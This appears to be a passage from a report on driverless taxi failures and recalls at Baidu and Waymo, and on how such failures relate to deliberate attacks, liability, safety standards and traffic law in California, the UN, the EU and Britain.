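### The standstill in Wuhan

Three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped across Wuhan, China, for a different reason. The police received the first reports at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more and that the police blamed a "system failure". That term is vague, and the police were still investigating. Nothing in their statement points to the roads, the traffic lights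 or an attacker.

The cars in San Francisco mostly got stuck in slow city traffic. Some of those in Wuhan stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads and on elevated highways, with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stationary taxis, according to Wang Zhen's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

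GDN Online reports that passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. A reporter quoted by ForkLog (2026) said that others stayed in the cars for more than an hour and that one needed 30 minutes to reach a customer service agent. Too many people seem to have needed help from Baidu's customer service at once, as happened with Waymo's remote staff and hotline.

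### What operators and critics say

Waymo defends the decision to wait because a car unsure about a junction where the signals are out might hit someone if it guesses wrong, and because staff usually answer quickly. The company also argues that the power cut was the main cause of the gridlock, since so many signals had failed that police had to direct traffic by hand. Both points are reasonable. None of the accounts of that evening mentions anyone hurt in a collision with a waiting Waymo car, and nobody has measured how much of the congestion the taxis caused.

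William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, also defended Waymo's performance, but he thought the jams could have cleared if the cars had had more freedom to act, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. In effect, he was saying that the cars asked for help too often, and Waymo's later changes suggest that the company agrees.

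Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, had warned about the problem in 2023. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, she accepted that stopping when uncertain is an important safety feature, but objected that a stopped car can block a junction, sometimes for hours, and keep emergency vehicles out. Crash statistics, which Waymo uses to show that its cars are safe, would not include a patient who waited 40 minutes for an ambulance.

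Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, puts more of the blame on management. He thinks a car that does not know what to do is supposed to stop, but that Waymo should have suspended its service sooner. The timeline partly supports him. Waymo acted fairly quickly, within an hour of the rise in requests, but by then signals had been dark for almost six hours. It had also begun returning cars to its depots at about 3 p.m., because its own buildings had lost power. An earlier suspension would have left fewer cars on the streets when the backlog began, but it would also have meant cancelling rides while the cars were still coping well.

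Smith asks whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached the "minimal risk condition" that a car unable to continue should reach under California's rules. A stop at the kerb plainly qualifies. A car that stops in the middle lane of a ring road, as in Wuhan, is no longer at risk of hitting something, but other traffic may run into it. Pulling over first would avoid most of that danger, but the software must still work well enough to find a gap and steer into it. If the fault prevents that, the car may only be able to stop in its lane.

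The critics' case is strongest for fleets. A single car has no information about whether 200 others are waiting for the same answer, so it cannot estimate how much harm one more stop will do. The operator has that information, and could limit how many cars wait at junctions in one district and send the rest to park before they get there.

Koopman also wants regulators to make companies prove they can cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could cut the mobile network along with the power. Staff could then not answer the cars' requests or tell them about the outage, so Waymo's main improvement since December would not help any car that had lost its connection. Those cars would have to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, or get off the road, without help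 from staff.

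## Do ordinary changes cause more failures than attacks?

On the public record, ordinary changes and obstacles have misled driverless cars far more often than attackers have. Between June 2024 and November 2026, Waymo filed six recalls after its cars hit a pole, gates and chains, drove into flood water and closed freeway lanes, or lost sight of a police officer directing traffic. The recalls cover at least 43 incidents, and none of the published accounts mentions an attacker. People have also attacked driverless taxis, mostly by blocking or damaging them rather than feeding their software false information.

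A recall of this kind rarely takes a car off the road. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, even after fixing it. Waymo owns its cars and usually fixes them with a wireless software update.

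### A worn line at a fork

The best-known crash involving worn lane markings happened to a Tesla with a driver at the wheel. On 23 March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot was heading south on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, where an exit lane splits off to the left. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the lane markings at the split were worn. Autopilot steered the car left into the wedge of unused road between the two lanes and sped up. The car hit the barrier at the end of the wedge at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver.

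After lane keeping failed, the collision warning gave no alert and the automatic emergency brakes did not engage, though both should have caught the error. The driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone, neither braked nor steered away. The board blamed the limits of Autopilot's vision software, the driver's distraction and his overreliance on Autopilot.

Damaged road equipment made the crash deadlier. A metal cushion in front of the concrete barrier should have absorbed much of the impact, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and California's transport department had not repaired it. The board concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had worked. Repairing it would not have kept the car in its lane, though, and the driver had already complained to his family that Autopilot veered towards that spot.

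### Poles, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles per hour. Nothing in the alley had changed. According to The Robot Report, the poles there stood at road level instead of behind a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. The software had given the pole "a low damage score", so the car did too little to avoid it.

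NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists both the driving software and the map as faulty components. Waymo corrected the software on 29 May and the map on 4 June. According to WTOP's *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles* (2024), the new map has a hard road edge between such poles and the drivable part of the road. The recall covered all 672 cars in the fleet.

A safety researcher's blog post, *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests that the car could probably have driven straight down the alley without trouble. The error appeared only when the car pulled over into an area the map presented as safe. The post also asks how the low damage score got through reviews, simulation and road tests. A stored map can work as a check on the rest of the software, but here the map and the damage score both understated the danger.

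Waymo's cars also collided with gates and chains. A chain across a driveway is thin and may be there only at night. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Waymo about seven such collisions since December 2022, and Waymo later told it about nine more. Nobody was hurt in any of the 16. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded, but doesn't specify how many collisions had each cause.

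Waymo says it had identified the problem before the regulator asked. It sent a software update to the whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024 and filed the recall of 1,212 cars in May 2025. The last collision in the filing happened on 11 December 2024, before the update had reached every car. Waymo claims only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

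### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, has called freeway driving very easy to learn but very hard to master, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*

The incidents that led to the first freeway recall began five months later, on 11 April 2026, when a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes these zones as pre-planned, so someone knew about the closures before the cars set out. An up-to-date map could have kept the cars off the ramps even if their cameras missed the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars better at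 identifying closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both. Sharper cameras would not prevent the second error, because it is one of planning rather than perception.

Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News about a similar ride that month (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). He saw construction signs and police lights, and then the car sped up. Police followed it until it left the freeway for a residential street.

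Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and filed a recall of 3,871 cars in June. By 29 June all its driverless cars had new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow down if the car might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of closures it knew about in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but Clubic reports a gradual return in late July. The later date may refer to rides for the public.

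The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo later reported eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. These presumably include what happened on 5 November, when three cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were running a traffic break. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that traffic bunches up behind it, giving crews ahead time to clear debris or a crash. No sign or cone marks the closure, so drivers have to infer it from what the police are doing. According to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the Waymo car briefly used the hard shoulder. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways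 After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

Also on 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to keep them away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Kelety reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day, though it kept testing with specialists at the wheel. Potter reports that the company called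 the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 cars for "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents since 1 October. On 30 November, the company was still working on a fix, and its cars were staying off freeways.

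Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, thinks the trouble comes from Waymo's move to end-to-end AI. He argues, according to Clubic, citing The Verge, that a model trained on examples can mishandle details such as the space between two cones. Waymo's filings neither confirm nor rule this out, but his explanation fits what the cars in the Bay Area did, which was to treat the space between the cones as a way through.

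High speed makes all these errors more dangerous. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 8 metres to stop from 40 kilometres per hour and 48 metres from 100. Remote staff can also do less to help at high speed. If someone takes five seconds to answer a query, a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels another 139 metres before it gets the reply.

### An officer out of sight

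After a crash on 8 May 2026, Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, also for 4,488 cars, over how they respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with another vehicle.

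A crash report that Waymo filed with the regulator probably describes the same event. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) leaves out the day but places the crash in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 on a May morning. An officer had directed the other car into the junction. The Waymo car was moving at 8 miles per hour. Both cars needed a tow, but the report lists no injuries.

The car apparently recognized the signal but then did not keep it in memory. By contrast, most of the production cars in the sign tests kept a sign in memory after the sign disappeared. Waymo finished sending out a correction on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is too early to tell whether it works.

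### Flood water before the warning

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. The failure was in the planning software rather than in perception.

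Waymo responded the same day with weather-related limits and map changes that kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, describes these measures. They made a car less likely to encounter a flood, but did not change what it would do if it encountered one. In its reply, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and asked for an amended report.

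The gap became apparent later in May, when a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory. The newspaper AJC reports that one car had to be recovered and that "a handful" of others got stuck for a time. Waymo said official alerts were only one of its weather sources, but evidently none kept the cars off the flooded streets in time. The April limits also targeted faster roads, so they may not have covered everywhere that cars got stuck.

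Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in a taxi that got stuck three times. The first time, it pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park. The second time, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests it had not recognised the water. The third time, under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water while cars in the other lane were getting through. Staff had to reverse it out twice, and a 20-minute trip took two and a half hours.

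Even a perfect weather service would miss some floods, such as those caused by burst water mains. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to that kind of flood, and the company did not answer.

### Which fixes lasted

Another Waymo recall involved a signal on a vehicle rather than a change to the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software.

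| Recall | What went wrong | Fix | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole, June 2024 | Low damage score for the pole; road edge missing from the map | New software and map | No later recall over poles |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | Poor detection or poor response | New software | No collision in the filing after the update reached every car |
| School buses, December 2025 | Car set off again too early | New software | Further violations; federal inquiry |
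| Flooding, May 2026 | Car detected water but drove on | Limits on where and when cars drive | Cars stuck in Atlanta the same month |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | Zone missed, or given too little weight | New software and better use of known closures | 11 more incidents from 1 October |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Closed lanes not recognised or avoided | No freeway driving | Final fix still in development on 30 November |
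| Police hand signals, November 2026 | Car moved off after losing sight of the officer | New software | Too early to tell |

The fixes for poles, gates and chains seem to have lasted, while those for floods and lane closures did not. A mapmaker can record a pole once because it stays in place, but the software has to recognise each lane closure afresh because the location and arrangement of cones change. The comparison is a little unfair to the later fixes. A car that uses freeways every night encounters far more closures than a city car encounters poles in the roadway, so a weak fix for poles could go unnoticed for years.

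### Attacks on the public record

Of the 43 incidents, 24 were entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones and 16 were collisions with gates or chains. The other three were a collision with a pole, an incident on a flooded road, and a collision at a junction under police control. Including the Atlanta flood and the school bus incidents would raise the total.

If every taxi that someone deliberately stopped counts as a failure, attackers caused nearly as many failures as the recalls cover. Police link about 30 hostile acts to the Denver egg-thrower alone, and the San Francisco protesters stopped more taxis with cones. But the software was right to stop when people deliberately halted the taxis. The recalls also leave out the long stops during the San Francisco power cut, which far outnumber both the hostile acts and the failures in the recalls.

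False inputs such as stickers, projected signs, lasers and slowly drifting satellite positions have all come from researchers, usually on closed roads or in simulation. The closest case to a hostile false signal reaching driverless taxis in service may be the interference with satellite signals in the Gulf, which was probably not aimed at the taxis.

Accidental disruption has misled the software of cars in service far more often than attacks have. The harm so far has been limited. None of the accounts of the six recalls reports an injury, and the death in Mountain View involved a system that needed an attentive driver.

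### What the counts leave out

Recalls are a poor measure of how often something goes wrong. The flooding recall followed one event and covered 3,791 cars, while the recall over construction zones followed at least 13 events and covered 3,871. The number of cars recalled mostly reflects the size of the fleet at the time. Recalls also depend on what a company and its regulator regard as a defect. A car that stops because a man has surrounded it with cones does not have a reportable defect, so attacks of that kind would not appear in recalls however common they became.

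Some attacks may also be mistaken for accidents, since a cone that a prankster moved looks like one that a lorry knocked over. Such attacks are unlikely to explain the 43 incidents, most of which involved something plainly real, such as a pole, a flood or a construction crew. Hidden attacks are more likely to be among the odd stops and swerves that nobody investigates because they caused no harm.

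A bigger reason for caution is that few people have had much to gain by misleading these cars. Waymo offers rides in 15 metropolitan areas, and the known attackers seem to have been protesters, vandals and people with a grudge. Someone who wants to annoy the company can do it by throwing eggs at its cars. One such person sharply increased the number of attacks in Denver.

Research on attacks has the opposite bias, because researchers look for the arrangement that works best and publish the successes.

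### Safe on average, unsafe at the cones

Waymo responds to criticism by citing its crash record. According to Potter, it most recently claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury. In June 2026 the company claimed a 13-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries, or about 92 per cent, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. An L.A. Times analysis, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling, though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road.

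These claims are compatible with the recalls. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics, however close it came to the workers. The incidents are also rare. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November come to about one in 260,000 trips. But most trips never pass a closed freeway lane, so the number of incidents per closure encountered would be a more useful figure, and the published accounts do not give it.

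An example with invented figures shows how an average can hide a dangerous situation. Suppose a fleet has one tenth of the human crash rate on 99 per cent of its miles, and three times the human rate on the other 1 per cent, near road works. With the human rate set at 1, the fleet's overall rate is

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.129,

which is 87 per cent below the human rate. The company could truthfully advertise that figure while its cars were three times as dangerous as human drivers to the people repairing the road.

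The average is a fair guide to the total harm from accidents, because road works make up only a small share of the miles driven. It is a much worse guide to the harm from attacks, because someone who can create the dangerous condition at will also controls how often the cars meet it. If the cars meet it on 20 per cent of their miles, the overall rate in the example rises to 0.68, and they lose most of their advantage over human drivers.

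### What an attacker can learn from an accident

An accident on the road involves the whole vehicle, whereas researchers who fool a detector in the laboratory still have to show that the effect carries over to the car's driving. On one day, seven commercial self-driving cars drove between cones into a closed lane. This is evidence that an ordinary arrangement of objects can misdirect a complete vehicle and that the error can repeat from car to car. It is stronger evidence than the sign studies gave for any of their stickers.

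An attacker who recreates an accidental failure also doesn't need a copy of the company's software to test, because the company's cars have already failed under the same conditions. Public recall reports make this easier by describing the conditions in which the cars fail.

An accident can closely resemble an attack. In Mountain View, a Tesla crashed after reaching worn lane paint, and a year later Tencent's stickers misled another Tesla. The two cars may not have had the same fault, but the crash gave anyone looking for a weakness in Tesla's lane keeping good reason to start with the paint.

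Only some accidental failures are useful to an attacker. An attacker cannot cause a storm, and a failure that depends on a rare combination of traffic and light may be hard to repeat. Cones and hand signals are much easier to imitate. Hogan asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. The hand-signal recall concerns cars that do not reliably obey real officers, and fixing that does not enable a car to determine which people to obey.

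Some fixes may help an impostor. A car that now remembers an order to stop after it loses sight of the officer may also remember a false one. If a car slows down whenever it might be in a construction zone, a few stray cones may be enough to slow it. Both changes are still worth making because the cars often meet real officers and real road works. A forged order to stop usually causes a delay, while missing a real one can put a car among people working on the road.

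Publishing failures helps defenders too. The company can correct the software, other companies can test their own cars for the same error, and regulators can keep the cars away from the dangerous conditions until the correction works. California's ban took driverless Waymo cars off freeways, so nobody can now use cones to mislead them there. The risk is greatest when a company describes a failure but leaves its cars in the same conditions, or announces a fix that does not work. Waymo's cars were back on the freeways within weeks of the June recall, and by the autumn they were driving into closed lanes again.

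## Who is responsible for the surroundings?

Suppose a contractor closes the right-hand lane of a city street overnight. A temporary arrow sign should direct traffic to the left of the cones, but points right, through a gap in the cones and towards the crew. A driverless taxi follows the arrow and hits a parked works lorry. The taxi's cameras record the same arrow whether the crew set the sign up wrongly, a passing lorry knocked it round, or someone turned it on purpose.

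People disagree about who should be responsible when a misleading map, road or signal causes a crash. Some think the operator must cope with any road that a competent human driver could handle. Others want road authorities to keep roads, and the data about them, suitable for self-driving cars. Still others would blame whoever interferes with the road. Current law and engineering standards include parts of all three views.

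### The competent driver as a yardstick

Britain already judges human drivers by this standard. The AA's *What's dangerous driving and what are the penalties?* defines dangerous driving as driving that "falls far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver" and is obviously dangerous. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must similarly aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

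The main argument for holding operators to this standard is that they choose which streets to serve, earn the fares, and can correct the software in every car at once. People also manage to drive on roads that have never been perfect.

The competent-driver standard is strict about some kinds of tampering and lenient about others. A competent driver can still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that misses the sign fails, even if the stickers were cleverly designed to fool it. A false satellite position would not move a human driver out of their lane, so a car that it moves also fails. But a well-made fake detour sign would fool most people, so a car that followed it would pass. This seems fair, because only the company can correct a weakness that people do not share. But it requires companies to withstand attacks that nobody has published yet.

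### What road authorities owe drivers

A repair to the road helps every vehicle that passes, including those with human drivers. A road crew also knows which lane it has closed, while a car has to infer this from cones. But taxpayers would pay for higher road standards, and a company could blame any crash on worn paint.

English law limits what road authorities must do to protect drivers. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a council's duty to maintain a road did not oblige it to paint a warning before a crest, although an earlier "SLOW" marking there had disappeared. An authority is more likely to be liable if it creates the danger itself. In *Bird v Pearce* (1979), a council resurfaced a road, covered the white lines at a junction and put up no temporary warning. The Court of Appeal held it partly responsible for the resulting crash.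 An operator in England would therefore struggle to win a claim over faded markings, but might succeed if the authority's own crew had put up a misleading sign.

Most rules written with machines in mind impose only light requirements. A 2019 EU directive requires member states to pay attention to whether drivers and driver-assistance systems can read markings and signs. The 2023 edition of the US national manual on signs and markings added a part on automated vehicles that gives road agencies points to consider.

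### Where an altered sign falls between the standards

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken and nobody has attacked it, such as low sun hiding a red light. Engineers look for such conditions, estimate how often cars will meet them, then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. Other documents cover cybersecurity.

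One of those is ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, which describes how to protect a vehicle's electronics throughout its life. UN Regulation 155 requires a certified process for managing cyber risks before a vehicle can be approved. It applies in countries including the UK, Japan and the EU's members, but not in the United States. California's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". The definition also covers communications, back-office systems and remote assistance.

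This definition clearly covers a false entry on an operator's map server, but on a plain reading it does not cover a sign that someone has turned by hand, because nobody has interfered with an electronic part.

Security researchers draw the boundary more widely. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) lists altered traffic signs among attacks on perception, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level attack as one that manipulates the vehicle's environment. The list of threats in Regulation 155 partly supports them, since it includes false satellite and V2X messages and a magnet that deceives a sensor connected to the gearbox. If the magnet counts, a pattern computed to deceive a camera arguably should too, but the list does not name signs or road markings.

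| Change | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Glare or worn paint | Covered | Not covered |
| Sign knocked round by a lorry | Covered | Not covered |
| Sign turned by a person | Doubtful, because someone did it on purpose | Doubtful, because nobody touched the electronics |
| Sticker computed to mislead a camera | Doubtful, for the same reason | Arguable |
| False satellite or V2X message | Not covered if deliberate | Covered |
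| False entry placed on a map server | Not covered | Covered |

A company can avoid the gap by analysing every misleading sign under ISO 21448, whoever moved it. But that method depends on how often cars encounter such signs. Suppose taxis encounter a turned sign on 1 in 100,000 trips and follow it one time in ten. At half a million trips a week, that is one mistake every two weeks. But if someone turned 20 signs in one night and ten taxis passed each sign, the taxis would make 20 mistakes that night.

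Cybersecurity engineers instead estimate how much time, skill and equipment an attack takes. Turning a sign takes almost none, so they would rank it as an easy attack. Their method therefore suits the problem better, although the sign may lie outside its formal scope. But their usual tools would not help much. For example, one of the two defences that Tsai and colleagues tested checks for changes to the car's software files, and turning a sign does not change those files.

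### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists what such an argument should address for a driverless vehicle. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco power cut, was the standard's main author.

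Under UL 4600, the company has to identify the road features its car depends on, such as markings, signs and radio links, and argue that the car remains acceptably safe when they are missing, damaged or misleading. It also has to explain how it checks and updates the map and what the car does when the map is wrong. The standard does not prescribe a particular test or a maximum error rate. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, also connect errors in a learned model to failures of the whole system.

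This approach suits altered surroundings because the company can start its argument from the misleading sign without establishing who moved it. Its weakness is that the company writes the argument, and both the company and its reviewers may fail to think of the arrangement that later causes a crash. Waymo's low damage score for utility poles passed the company's own reviews in this way.

### California's rules of April 2026

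California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety case from every company that wants to deploy driverless cars. The case must cover five areas: functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. A company could discuss a turned sign under several of these, so its safety case need not repeat the gap between the ISO standards. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the case.

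The company must also certify that its cars respond to the road as traffic law requires, except where safety demands otherwise. Drivers must normally obey official signs, but under this exception the taxi may ignore the arrow sign that directs it at a road crew.

The company must have a process for updating maps "on a continual basis" as streets change, including "consideration of reliable public information, when appropriate". The rule doesn't define reliable information or set a deadline for using it, so a company that ignored a published lane closure could still argue that it hadn't broken the rule. A privately owned self-driving car may not drive itself on public roads until it has installed the maker's latest validated updates. Drivers and remote staff for heavy trucks may not choose an alternative route using only commercial map programs that don't show which roads the truck may legally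 use.

The rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice, from a remote driver, who steers or brakes it in real time. Both need a driving licence. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that a foreign licence is enough, so the staff can work abroad. Companies must disclose the average and maximum signal delay between cars and remote assistants, and use a backup communications network.

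Since July 2026, companies must also answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. This rule would have prohibited the 53-minute wait during the power cut. Emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, such as a flooded street or a fire scene, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. But an impostor could use such orders to empty a district of taxis, so companies need to verify who sent them.

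Police in California can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but the notice carries no set penalty, according to the California State Assembly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can go further by restricting a fleet's size, area, hours or types of road. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. In November 2026 it used the new power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

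Companies must report each "immobilization", a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. The Assembly's paper gives the San Francisco power cut as an example, but most of the cars that stopped that day later drove on by themselves, so those stops would not meet the definition. A similar jam today could produce a few dozen reports instead of more than a thousand.

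### International, British and federal rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as a way to prevent "fragmented national approaches". GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the new UN regulation as number 185. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through a safety case and a company-wide safety management system, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026).

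According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on these and on monitoring cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach has some advantages, because companies could easily prepare for a fixed test with one altered sign. But it depends heavily on the quality of the company's argument and on the official who reviews it.

The rules on remote assistance are less settled. The regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal is for the drafters to distinguish between monitoring, assistance and intervention. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group on the next version planned its first meeting for December 2026, with assessments against a "competent and careful driver" on the agenda.

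EU vehicle approval incorporates UN regulations (European Commission, 2025). The EU's own 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles is clearer about remote staff, allowing them to intervene but not to drive the car.

In Britain, the 2024 Act allows ministers to require traffic authorities to provide digital information about measures such as speed limits and road closures. California's fleet regulations place no such duty on the public bodies that set traffic rules.

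The United States has no federal standard for how well driving software must cope with altered roads. The federal regulator relies on recalls and crash reports. Companies filed 927 crash reports in the year before California's hearing in June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. A bill called the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set federal safety standards and strengthen the regulator's authority, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

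### Work-zone data feeds

A work-zone data feed is a file of current and planned road works that computers can read over the internet. In the United States, state transport departments, cities and toll-road operators publish many of these feeds. The Work Zone Data Exchange, a format developed with the federal transport department, gives them a common structure. An entry can include the road and direction, where the works begin and end, the start and finish times, and which lanes are open. It can also show whether the times and positions are verified or only estimated.

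The data usually reaches a car indirectly. A contractor or road crew reports a closure to the road authority, which adds it to the feed. A map company or fleet operator downloads the feed, matches the entry to its own map, and sends the change to its cars. The routing software can then avoid the closed lane, or the car can slow down before the cones. California's transport department publishes its freeway closures this way and shows whether the crew has reported a closure in place.

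Each step in reporting a closure adds delay. Suppose a crew reports the closure 10 minutes after setting out the cones, the authority refreshes its feed every 5 minutes, and the operator downloads it every 5 minutes. The report may take up to 20 minutes to reach the cars. If one of the operator's taxis passes every 4 minutes, five of them could reach the cones before the report arrives. Publishing planned closure times helps only if the crew keeps to them. If a crew starts half an hour early, the feed wrongly shows the lane as open for that half hour.

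If a clerk enters a closure as northbound instead of southbound, cars avoid an open road and get no warning about the closed one. A deliberate false entry could divert every fleet that reads the feed. As with signed maps, a valid signature would not prove the entry true.

The cautious rule for V2X messages works here too. The car may slow down for a listed closure, but it should never treat a missing entry as proof that a lane is open. Under this rule, a car that can recognise cones by itself loses only an early warning when data is late or missing.

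Liability for harm caused by bad data is less clear. California's mapping rule binds the vehicle company, not the publisher of the feed. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, can treat a digital service as part of a product that needs it. It gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example. A carmaker could therefore be liable for a defective traffic service under its control. The directive probably doesn't treat a public feed that the car merely reads as part of the car.

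### The law on interfering with signs and roads

Under section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, it is an offence in England and Wales to intentionally interfere with a road, a vehicle or traffic equipment without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Traffic equipment includes lawfully placed signs and the barriers and lights around road works. The *Road Traffic Act 1991*, which introduced the offence, set a maximum prison sentence of seven years.

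Parliament wrote this long before driverless taxis existed, but it fits many of the attacks in earlier sections. Turning the arrow sign is interference with traffic equipment. Stickers on the asphalt are things placed "on or over a road", and a cone on a taxi's bonnet could count as interference with a vehicle. A laser aimed at a lidar might count too, though a court would have to decide. A false entry in an online map is harder to fit, since the map is neither on the road nor traffic equipment. If the attacker broke into a server, computer crime law would be a more obvious choice.

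The requirement of obvious danger is hard to apply to stickers that only software misreads, because a passer-by would see a legible stop sign and no danger. But what the accused knew also counts under the section. Someone who had computed the pattern to hide the sign from cars could hardly claim that the danger was not obvious to them. A person who put up an ordinary sticker and accidentally confused a car would have a good defence.

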